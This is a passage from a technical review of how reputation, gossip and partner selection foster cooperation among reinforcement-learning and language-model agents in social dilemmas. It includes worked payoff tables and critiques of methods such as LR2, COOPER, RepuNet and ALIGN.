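One solution is to give the judge a way to influence what others learn. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and colleagues did this with a method called LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward). They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Every agent had two policies, both trained with PPO. One chose whether to cooperate, and the other gave each neighbour a rating from 0 to 1. A running average of these ratings formed the neighbour's reputation, which scaled its reward:

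reward = [β + (1 − β) × reputation] × game payoff

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole payoff and an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

Training alternates between the two policies. The agents first update how they act, using the scaled rewards. They then play again, and each agent adjusts its ratings according to how they changed its neighbours' behaviour. A rating therefore benefits the judge if it leads a neighbour to cooperate. To work out a rating's effect, the judge must know how its neighbours' policies respond to a change in reward, which it could not learn just by playing with them.

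The judge aims to earn more from a neighbour than it earns from its neighbours on average. The published formula adds up these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the working version presumably treats each neighbour separately. The judge also receives a penalty for disagreeing with others who rate the same neighbour. Ren and colleagues tried six weights between 0 and 1 for this penalty, and 0.2 gave the most cooperation.

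The table shows how often agents cooperated after 200,000 steps in two of the games, written as donation games.

| Method | b = 1.1, c = 0.1 | b = 1.3, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Ratings as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Ratings that also scale rewards (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

When cooperation was cheap, agents needed only to see the ratings. In the harder game, cooperation depended on the change in rewards.

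The agents learned to rate cooperators at about 0.75 and defectors below 0.1, which resembles image scoring. Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned ratings with fixed norms. The next table gives cooperation at four values of b, which is also the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

| Source of ratings | b = 1.30 | b = 1.33 | b = 1.35 | b = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
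| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In their figures, learned ratings did barely better than image scoring, and simple standing did better than both at the two highest values of b. This contradicts their conclusion that learned ratings generally do better than fixed norms, especially in harder dilemmas. Image scoring failed with ordinary Q-learners, so its success here probably comes from the scaled rewards.

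LR2 is also fragile. At b = 1.30, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents ignored reputation in their rewards, and to zero when 30% did. Cooperation also collapsed when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

### Does scaling rewards discourage generosity?

Song and colleagues object that LR2 punishes generous agents who have a good reputation. The table gives a worked example with b = 5, c = 1 and β = 0.5.

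| What the agent does | Game payoff | Reward with reputation 1 | Reward with reputation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a defector | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

An agent with a good reputation bears the full loss from helping a defector, while one with a bad reputation bears only half. Such losses are common early in training, when few agents cooperate. If fewer than one partner in five cooperates, a cooperator loses on average, and it loses more if its reputation is better.

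But a good reputation also doubles the gain from mutual cooperation, from 2 to 4. Song and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the larger losses a flaw. Since the formula multiplies every payoff in a round by the same number, it cannot change which action has the higher payoff in that round. The deciding factor is the action's effect on reputation, and therefore on later rewards. In the table, a persistent defector with a reputation of 0 earns 2.5 per round from cooperators, while a cooperator with a reputation of 1 earns 4.

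This reasoning also explains why LR2 is so sensitive to β. The next table uses b = 1.33 and c = 0.33 and assumes reputations of 0.75 for cooperators and 0.1 for defectors, close to the values the agents learned.

| β | Cooperator's reward per cooperating neighbour | Defector's reward per cooperating neighbour | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 55% |
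| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 4% |

Cooperation disappeared almost exactly where lasting defection became more profitable. The obstacle to starting cooperation described in the objection is therefore real, but LR2 can still sustain cooperation when β is low enough.

Two later comparisons with LR2 also changed the method. Song and colleagues let reputations range from −1 to 1. With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of −1 gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Lin and colleagues followed the default in LR2's released code, which adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff. In the game with b = 1.33, an agent that defected once against four cooperating neighbours would gain about 1.3 points but lose about 2.6 points of this bonus over time. The results for different values of β must come from the scaling formula, because the code uses it only for values below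 1.

### How COOPER learns to judge

Song and colleagues leave the game's rewards unchanged in their own method, COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation). Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and shares its scores with its neighbours in a fixed social network. The agents meet in random pairs, and at each step three neural networks run in this order:

1. The gossip module combines the agent's own scores with those of its neighbours.
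2. The policy sees the resulting score for the current partner, along with an estimate of the agent's own reputation, and chooses an action.
3. The interaction module updates the partner's score, based on the agent's last two encounters with that partner.

During training, the interaction module comes before the policy, so the policy receives the score as it stands after the encounter. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected. Because the policy's choice depends on the score, the algorithm can pass the same correction back to the two modules that produced the score. Agents therefore learn to give scores that help them choose their own actions.

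This gives a judge a reason to keep scores that are useful to itself, but no direct reason to make them useful to others.

A possible drawback of the training order is that the policy learns from a score that already depends on the action it is learning to choose, because the record of the latest encounter includes the agent's own action. That information does not exist yet when the agent has to act.

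COOPER learns entirely from the rewards of the game when all the agents are learners. Song and colleagues describe it this way in general, but when they tested it among agents with fixed rules, they added a penalty for scores that differed from the neighbours' average. The penalty pushes a learner toward the existing norm whether or not following it increases the learner's game rewards, so these tests do not show that COOPER could have discovered the norm from those rewards alone.

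### One learner among fixed agents

In these tests, one COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed rules. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the results are averages over six runs. When one agent helped another, the helper lost 0.3 and the recipient gained 0.5, a much lower ratio of gain to loss than in most of the games described so far.

In one group, the fixed agents played a version of tit-for-tat that also refused partners with a low score. The learner soon cooperated consistently with the fixed agents.

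In another, the fixed agents defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. They raised a partner's score by 0.25 each time it cooperated and lowered it by the same amount each time it defected. Without gossip, the learner would have to help one of these agents three times, losing a total of 0.9 in payoff, before getting any help back. It learned to do so. When it was central in the network, the good scores it gave others also spread, and the fixed agents began to cooperate with one another.

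The third group mixed both types with two agents that always cooperated. The learner gave the three types different scores and cooperated slightly less with the unconditional cooperators. It could not exploit them freely, because news of its defections would have reached the others.

Song and colleagues conclude that COOPER can adapt to different norms. But all the fixed agents that used reputations judged others by image scoring and differed only in how they acted on the scores, so the tests do not show whether COOPER could learn to refuse bad partners under stern judging. One rival method was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it used stern judging in a population that used image scoring.

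### Ten learners together

When all ten agents used COOPER, they cooperated 73% of the time on a scale-free network, where a few agents have many links and the rest have few. Cooperation was lower on the other networks, and lowest when every agent was linked to every other. Agents trained with ordinary PPO ended up defecting. In the Coin Game, where agents collect coins on a small grid and taking a coin of the wrong colour harms the other player, COOPER raised cooperation only moderately.

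Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation, and removing the interaction module prevented it. Without the interaction module, the scores aren't based on what agents have done, so gossip only spreads arbitrary numbers.

Cooperation also depended heavily on the conditions. The table shows results on scale-free networks.

| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 73% |
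| All scores start at −1 | 56% |
| Scores start at random | 48% |
| All scores start at 1 | 38% |
| Agents can misreport their scores | 47% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |

Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. Limited training may be another reason. They trained every group size for 30,000 steps but made episodes longer for larger groups, so groups of ten played 600 episodes and groups of 60 played only 100.

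### A shared rule of taking turns

On the fully connected network, all ten agents learned the same pattern of behaviour, even though disagreeing carried no penalty. This is good evidence that self-learning agents can arrive at a shared rule, but the rule was unusual. The agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with partners they had just refused. Under the leading eight norms, by contrast, agents in good standing would keep cooperating with one another.

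According to Song and colleagues, an agent lowers a partner's score by about 1 after helping it and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners with scores above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6. The score therefore records what the agent did last time and gives little information about whether its partner behaved well. The training order may have encouraged this, because it makes the score depend on the agent's own latest action.

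Two agents that follow this rule and start with scores of 0 both cooperate in the first round and earn 0.2 each. They then both defect and earn nothing, and the cycle repeats. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gains nothing. The table also includes a deviation they did not check.

| Behaviour against a partner that follows the rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
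|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defects once, then returns to the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The partner's decisions depend only on its own previous actions, so it keeps helping a permanent defector every second round. Under the published rules, always defecting earns two and a half times as much as taking turns, so taking turns is not an equilibrium. This calculation leaves out gossip, which might offer some protection.

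On the scale-free network, the hub agents behaved similarly. Agents with few links cooperated after every outcome except mutual cooperation, after which they only sometimes cooperated. This helps explain the higher cooperation on that network, but it also means these agents helped partners who had just exploited them. Adding a permanent defector to a trained group would show whether the learned scores protect cooperation at all.

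Two agents met about five times per episode, so they could take turns. The results therefore do not show that learners can develop a norm for judging strangers.

### Tracing a reward through other agents' reputations

COOPER's agents learn scores for their own use. Lin and colleagues designed a learner that models its opponents and can also work out how its ratings of others will affect its own later rewards. Donations range from 0 to 1, and the recipient rates the donor on the same scale.

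The learner fits its model of the opponents to the donations and ratings it can observe, then replays the encounters against that model. It uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in its own giving or rating would change its total reward. Lin and colleagues call this the reciprocity gradient.

They demonstrate the calculation with three untrained agents, b = 2 and c = 1:

| Step | Donation | Rating of the donor | Learner's reward |
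|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner gives 0.503 to agent A | 0.393 | −0.503 |
| 2 | Agent B gives 0.559 to the learner | 0.466 | +1.118 |
| 3 | Learner gives 0.500 to agent B | 0.556 | −0.500 |

The total is 0.115. The learner's first donation affects this total directly, through its cost, and indirectly, because A's rating influences how much B gives. The learner's rating of B matters only because it affects how much the learner gives B in the third step. In an episode this short, the learner's only reason to choose one rating over another is therefore to reduce that donation.

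A rating can bring in more help only if the agent that receives it responds to it. Lin and colleagues designed opponents that do. One of them gives more when its own reputation and its partner's are both high. If the learner's reputation is 0.8, this opponent gives 0.5 when its own reputation is 0.2 and 0.95 when its own is 0.8. With b = 10, praising this opponent can therefore raise the learner's reward from 5 to 9.5 points per donation.

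The learner faced this opponent and a permanent defector, and it simultaneously learned how to give and how to rate. In all 20 runs, it gave more to partners with a good reputation and rated generous donors higher. It received no bonus for either behavior, and the ratings had no meaning to it at the start.

Learning to judge was much harder than learning to act. A donation changes the learner's own reputation, which others respond to directly, while a rating changes someone else's reputation and affects the learner only indirectly. The corrections for rating were about ten times weaker at the start, so Lin and colleagues gave the rating network a learning rate 100 times higher.

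This was not enough when each donor met each recipient only once per episode. The corrections for rating became another five times weaker, and in all seven runs the learner ended up giving everyone the same rating. In six of those runs, it still treated partners differently according to their reputations. The learner could use reputations with partners it met so rarely, but it no longer had enough incentive to help produce them.

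Larger groups weaken that incentive too. In one test, the learner could change only its ratings. Half of its opponents always defected, and the other half gave more when their own reputation was good. The learner earned 1.20 points per encounter in a group of three but only 0.78 in a group of 30, although training was shorter in the larger group. With 30 agents, the learner supplies one of the 29 sets of ratings that determine each opponent's reputation.

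## Choosing partners with limited information

In most of the experiments so far, agents played with random partners or with their neighbors on a fixed grid, so a good reputation could help an agent only by changing how those partners treated it. When agents choose their own partners, reputation also affects how many games an agent plays and with whom.

### How a good record attracts partners

Suppose each of 20 agents picks a partner every round, and that partner cannot refuse. Five agents always cooperate, the other 15 always defect, and everyone picks a cooperator. On average, each cooperator plays five games per round: one it starts, one another cooperator starts and three that defectors start. Each defector plays only the game it starts. The table uses payoffs common in this research. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. When a defector exploits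 a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Games per round | Points per game | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Defector | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Defectors earn more per game, but cooperators earn more in total because they play more often. This result depends on the payoffs, which are those of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 point for each player in every game. Without the extra point, cooperators would earn 1 point per round and defectors 3. When everyone plays equally often, adding a constant like this doesn't change who earns more.

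Partner choice can also give cooperators better partners. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) calculated how much this benefits agents that learn by directly adjusting their probability of cooperating. In their model, an agent keeps its partner if both cooperated and otherwise gets a new one at random.

Suppose half of the population always cooperates and the other half never does. An agent that cooperates in the first round meets a cooperator half of the time and keeps it. The rest of the time it draws a new partner, which is a cooperator in half of the cases. Its chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it had defected. The difference, 0.25, is the variance of the cooperation rates in the population. Over two rounds, the total advantage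 of cooperating is

b × variance − 2c

Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c in each round, so c counts twice, but only cooperation in the first round can affect a later partner. The variance in cooperation rates cannot exceed 0.25, so b must be more than eight times c. Longer episodes relax this condition. If everyone cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and keeping a partner brings no advantage.

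Chance can create the necessary variety in strategies. In one simulation, b was 3, c was 0.1 and the initial variance was 0.05, so the formula gives cooperating a slight disadvantage of 0.05. The population still split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. With a high enough learning rate, a cooperative cluster formed even when all the agents started with the same strategy.

### The first experiment with chosen partners

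In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) showed that Q-learners can discover the value of partner choice themselves. Their agents played for the payoffs in the example above. Each agent used one network to choose a partner, based on everyone's last move, and another to play, based only on the partner's last move. The agents soon defected and never learned to cooperate when they were paired at random, but they went through four stages when they could choose their partners.

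| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | To defect, while still choosing partners poorly |
| 2,500–5,000 | To choose partners that had just cooperated, and exploit them |
| 5,000–15,000 | To retaliate against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators |
| After 15,000 | Most played tit-for-tat, and mutual cooperation was by far the most common outcome |

The agents learned which partners to choose before they learned to cooperate. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the partners they chose had cooperated in their previous game, and mutual cooperation had become more common than exploitation.

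An agent's record showed its last move but not the reason for it. An agent that retaliated against a defector therefore looked like a defector itself, as it would under image scoring, and attracted fewer partners. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss of partners and earned the most during the third stage. They relied on other agents to deter defectors, which is a form of second-order free riding.

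Most agents learned to retaliate anyway, possibly because of the same credit problem that makes learning harder under stern judging. Defecting against a defector immediately earns 1 point instead of 0, whereas the loss of partners comes later, and the playing network does not receive the agent's own record as input. In this case, the difficulty of learning the value of a good record may have helped to restrain defectors.

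More exploration moved the agents through the stages faster but left them less cooperative. With too little exploration, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Partner choice is not always enough to produce cooperation either. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishment experiment, agents that chose partners once every ten rounds still ended up defecting when punishment was unprofitable.

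### One witness per game

The 2019 experiment made every agent's last move public. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption but kept the same payoffs. Each agent remembers the last move it knows of for every other agent. It uses this memory to choose a partner and to decide how to treat that partner.

When agents knew only how others had treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. In the original design, only the agent that picked a partner learned from the choice. Letting both agents learn from it raised mutual cooperation to just over 40%.

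In the Observer Model, one randomly chosen outsider also watches each game and remembers both moves. With 30 agents, this raised mutual cooperation above 90%. In a separate test without witnesses, agents that used public information 30% of the time, and their own experience otherwise, reached about 85% mutual cooperation.

Agents without witnesses kept returning to the few partners they knew. They chose 1.5 different partners per episode on average, compared with 4.26 in the Observer Model, so they had little recent information about anyone else when a partner changed its strategy. Agents that always cooperated were very popular in these groups, and at one point 18 different agents chose each of them per episode. Most of the population still defected, so the cooperators' popularity mainly exposed them to exploitation.

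Leung and colleagues conclude that direct experience is especially inadequate in large groups. The larger the group, the less often an agent observes each of the others. On average, an agent plays two games per round and witnesses one more, in which it sees both players' moves. If all choices were random, an agent in a group of 30 would make four observations per round, so it would observe each of the 29 others roughly once every seven rounds. Without witnessing games, it would take twice as long. The table compares this interval with the results for different groups.

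| Agents | Witnesses per game | Rounds between observations of the same agent | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7 | Over 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 12 | About 85% |
| 50 | 2 | 8 | Over 90% |

A second witness makes up for the larger group, as one would expect if cooperation depends on how recent the agents' information is.

As in the 2019 experiment, the agents first learned whom to choose. In the first 1,000 episodes, exploitation was the most common outcome. Mutual defection then fell sharply as agents learned to find cooperators, but until episode 12,500 they exploited those partners about as often as they cooperated with them. Tit-for-tat spread over the next 4,500 episodes, and mutual cooperation passed 90% at around episode 17,000.

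Leung and colleagues obtained these results with a learning rate of 0.005 and an exploration rate of 0.01, which they selected after trying many combinations. Halving the exploration rate delayed the rise in cooperation from episode 12,500 to about 25,000. Raising it to 0.05 sped up learning but kept mutual cooperation below 80%. Random moves explain only part of this shortfall, because two agents that both prefer to cooperate would still do so in 95% of their games. The rest is probably because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally, which made the population easier to exploit. Changing the learning rate had similar effects.

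### When more information helps defectors

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found that more information can also make cooperation harder. Their 32 agents chose partners and played a game in which b was five times c. When the agents saw only a candidate's last move, mutual cooperation spread within 50,000 rounds and lasted. When they also saw who the candidate was, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% and then fell below 30%.

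An agent that knows its partner's identity can learn a separate response to each partner. Few agents choose a known defector, so the defector mostly plays the partners it picks and only needs to learn how to exploit those. A popular cooperator attracts many exploiters and has to learn to retaliate against each one separately. If agents can't identify their partners, what the cooperator learns from one exploiter applies to all of them.

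When agents knew each other's identities, seeing the last five or ten moves instead of a shorter record raised mutual cooperation above 50%. When they did not, longer records delayed the peak of cooperation to around 100,000 rounds. A single cooperative move could come from an unconditional cooperator or from an agent that retaliates, but a longer record helps defectors tell the two apart and choose the unconditional cooperator.

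In this experiment, Son and colleagues used payoffs that made two defectors lose 0.2 each, and partner choice still produced cooperation. Cooperation therefore does not depend on an extra point for every game.

### Leaving a partner without knowing the next one

Agents can benefit from partner choice even when strangers have no reputation. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 Q-learners knew nothing about a new partner but could leave after any game and get another at random. They learned to defect in the first game with a new partner, usually stay, and then cooperate. Mutual cooperation reached 75% after 5 million episodes.

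The initial defection discourages agents from exploiting one partner after another. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points per round, mutual defection earns 1 and exploitation earns 5. An agent that exploits each partner in the second round and then leaves would alternate between earning 1 and 5 points. This averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, so the deterrent is only just strong enough if every new partner cooperates in the second round. Agents still changed partners about a quarter of the time, and defection in first games probably explains much of the shortfall in cooperation.

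In an earlier version, described in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents could see a new partner's previous move. They learned to play tit-for-tat, leave defectors and stay with cooperators.

Defectors can escape retaliation if players are free to leave their partners. Even so, in the evolutionary model in *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025), cooperation was substantially higher when players could leave, partly because cooperators ended up together.

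### How clusters form when agents choose neighbours

Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents at fixed positions on a grid to decide whether to cooperate and which of their four neighbours to play with. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, a defector earned slightly more than 1 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0.

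Cooperation fell during the first 3,000 steps, while small clusters of cooperators survived among defectors. As the agents learned whom to play with, cooperators inside the clusters played one another more often and those at the edges avoided defectors. Defectors earned less and gradually switched to cooperating, so the clusters expanded. When the payoff for exploitation was 1.20, 99% of agents ended up cooperating, but only 29% did when it was 1.26.

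A cooperator gains nothing directly by avoiding a defector in this game, because it earns 0 whether it plays with the defector or not. The benefit is indirect, since the defector loses a victim. The reward may have helped the agents learn this, because it also depended on how their payoffs compared with the population's average payoff for the other action. The method is therefore partly social learning, so the results are weaker evidence of what agents can learn from their own experience.

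In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025) had 100 agents learn from their own rewards and let them break links with neighbours and form links with strangers. The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes, then to break links with defectors and keep those with cooperators, and finally to reciprocate. From about episode 10,000, all of them cooperated. When agents could not change their links, mutual defection prevailed.

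### Gossip among changing neighbours

A witness in the Observer Model does not share its information. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents share their opinions of one another but do not choose their partners. In one game, agents are randomly regrouped every round. In the other, their neighbours change as they move around a map.

Each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1 of every other agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent counts its partner's cooperation as +1, and its partner's defection as −1 if the agent itself cooperated. If both defected, its opinion stays the same. The agent combines the +1 or −1 with its old opinion, then averages the result with the opinions of all agents within a certain distance.

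Suppose the old opinion has a weight of 0.9 and the observer rates an agent at 0.5. If that agent exploits the observer, the observer's opinion of it falls to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. If two agents within range rate the exploiter at 0.8 and 0.65, gossip then raises the observer's opinion to 0.6.

An agent's reputation is the group's average opinion of it, smoothed over recent updates. Agents can see opinions before they act, and they also receive their own reputation as an extra reward at every step.

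In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in groups of five. Those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without always ended up defecting. The additional reward for reputation could explain this result by itself. Among cooperators, a persistent defector earns 3 points per round from the game but loses up to 1 for its bad reputation, for a total of 2. A persistent cooperator earns 2 from the game and up to 1 for its good reputation, for a total of 3. Cooperation is therefore more rewarding even if no agent acts on the opinions.

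How far gossip spread made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest this is because agents already met much of the group directly. Another reason may be that sharing opinions with everyone makes the opinions more alike without changing their average, which determines the additional reward. All three distances tested in this game allowed some gossip, so the comparison does not show whether gossip was necessary.

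The second game, Harvest, did include agents with reputations but no gossip. Ten agents collected apples, which regrow more slowly when few are left nearby, and could temporarily remove one another from the game. Without reputations, agents collected about 50 apples each per episode by the end of training. With reputations, they collected more than 110, rising slightly as gossip spread further. Wider gossip also led agents to leave more apples for later and to target agents with bad reputations more accurately when removing others.

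However, returns were less equal when gossip reached everyone. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation risked being removed wherever it went and had little chance to recover. Gossip limited to nearby agents kept most of the benefits without this inequality.

The additional reward may again account for much of the improvement over agents without reputations. An average reputation of 0.5 adds 500 points over an episode of 1,000 steps, more than four times what the agents earned from apples.

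Wu and Silva assumed that all gossip was truthful and did not test lies or communication errors. Honest agents could still spread unfair opinions, because an agent in Harvest that sees no apples lowers its opinion of every agent in view, even those that took none. False gossip could do more damage, as misreported scores did in COOPER.

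## Language-model agents that track reputations

Large language models learn to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, and developers then usually tune them to follow instructions. An agent built on such a model can read the rules of a donation game and play it sensibly at once, whereas a Q-learner starts with no knowledge of the game. Cooperation among language-model agents may therefore come from their earlier training rather than from anything they learned in the experiment.

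These agents can change their behaviour in three ways:

- **Fine-tuning:** Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, according to the rewards it earns.
- **Notes within a run:** The weights stay fixed, but the agent reads a record of earlier rounds before each decision.
- **Passing on strategies:** Researchers remove the agents that earn least and show new agents the strategies of those that earned most.

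Only fine-tuning matches the trial-and-error learning of the agents in the other experiments, while passing on strategies is a form of social learning. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that when a model's weights stay fixed, the norms that emerge depend on its existing biases and the wording of the prompts.

### Strategies passed from one generation to the next

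*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which populations of 12 agents played a donation game. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. Each started with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds a donor could give up any share of its resources. The recipient received twice that amount (b = 2c). No pair met twice, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

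Before the game, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

Donors saw a short chain of past donations. For example, a donor might read that its recipient A gave 10% of its resources to B in the last round, that B gave 5% to C in the round before, and that C gave 50% to D before that. The donor could then tell whether A had given little to a generous partner or to a mean one. This distinction matters under stern judging but not under image scoring, and the agents had to decide for themselves how to interpret the record.

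Average resources rose reliably across generations only in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose and then collapsed in several runs.

The earnings exaggerate differences in generosity because donations compound. The table shows average final resources if every donor always gives the same share.

| Share given | Average final resources |
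|---|---|
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave 50–54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails below some initial level. But even if starting generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have had the lowest starting values by chance one time in ten.

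Donations could also have risen because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read. This often happened in the best Claude run, though in the best GPT-4o run new agents often wrote less generous strategies. Such a bias could raise or lower donations even if success had no effect on who survived, and Vallinder and Hughes did not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports a different experiment that includes a suitable control, a neutral condition without selection.

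When donors saw only the recipient's last act, cooperation increased less with Claude, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. The experiment did not test donors who saw nothing about the recipient's past, so it does not show how much of the cooperation depended on reputation.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by giving up some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, average resources increased for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, while Claude agents did so in only 0.06%, or roughly four of about 7,200 encounters across five runs. Punishment itself can therefore hardly explain Claude's improvement. The prompt's warning that others might punish could have had an effect, but the Claude runs varied so much that the improvement could also be due to chance.

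OpenAI's model ranked last in cooperation in 2024, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models. The 2026 paper used a different selection process.

### Reputations written in words

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, which lets agents in a multi-agent system (MAS) form and share opinions of one another. RepuNet works entirely through prompts. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. It also assesses its own reputation.

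An agent that is pleased or displeased with its partner can gossip to a third agent. The listener rates how credible the gossip is, based partly on the gossiper's own reputation, and updates its opinion of the agent being discussed. Agents also choose which agents to stay connected to for future encounters.

Each experiment had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described ten as rational and self-interested and ten as altruistic and cooperative. In a second scenario, residents were asked to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but helped the community. In a third, a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could then break the promise. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

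| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own assessments. Without reputation, cooperation fell below 20% only in the groups that also had no gossip, though Ren and colleagues state the result without that qualification. With gossip alone, results in the prisoner's dilemma varied widely between runs.

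The agents responded to experience. If the ten altruists had kept cooperating and everyone had played equally often, cooperation could not have fallen below 50%, so most of the altruists must have stopped. By the same reasoning, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time with RepuNet. The 86% figure is less certain because other agents cut their links with defectors. If defectors therefore played fewer games, the cooperation rate could have risen without any agent changing its behaviour in those games.

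It is also unclear whether the information about partners increased cooperation. RepuNet repeatedly prompts agents to write about trustworthiness, including their own, which may suggest to the model that it ought to cooperate. Researchers could test this by keeping these prompts but shuffling the reputations among partners. If cooperation stayed high, the information in the reputations could not be the cause.

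In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only self-interested agents, prompting each to maximize its own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair met twice. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor's conduct, in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval or disapproval.

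The table shows cooperation in a game with no fixed end. Reasoning models are designed to work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Type in the study | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
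| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Without gossip, a donor's conduct stays private and helping brings no return. The reasoning models never helped in this case, so their cooperation when gossip was available was not simply a habit of being helpful.

Zhu and colleagues also tested games with a known last round. Helping in that round brings no later benefit, so a good reputation earned in the round before has no value, and the same argument applies back to the first round. Reasoning models mostly defected in these games even with gossip, while some chat models cooperated often. In the game without a fixed end, cooperation generally fell when the agents had a lower discount factor γ, especially among reasoning models. In theory, cooperation can last if γ is at least c/b, essentially the same threshold as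 for Q-learners under the leading eight norms.

But the agents had little chance to learn this by trial and error. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, even though the game was described as endless. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated every time, so it never experienced the consequences of defecting. It probably inferred the value of a good reputation from the rules, using knowledge from its earlier training.

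Language also helps agents agree on what a reputation means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were told that 1 was positive. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. Q-learners under stern judging also had to agree on what labels meant, but language models already share an understanding of words of praise and criticism.

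Gossip also gave some protection against exploitation. Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always defected. With most models, they out-earned a pair of defectors that praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else.

### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

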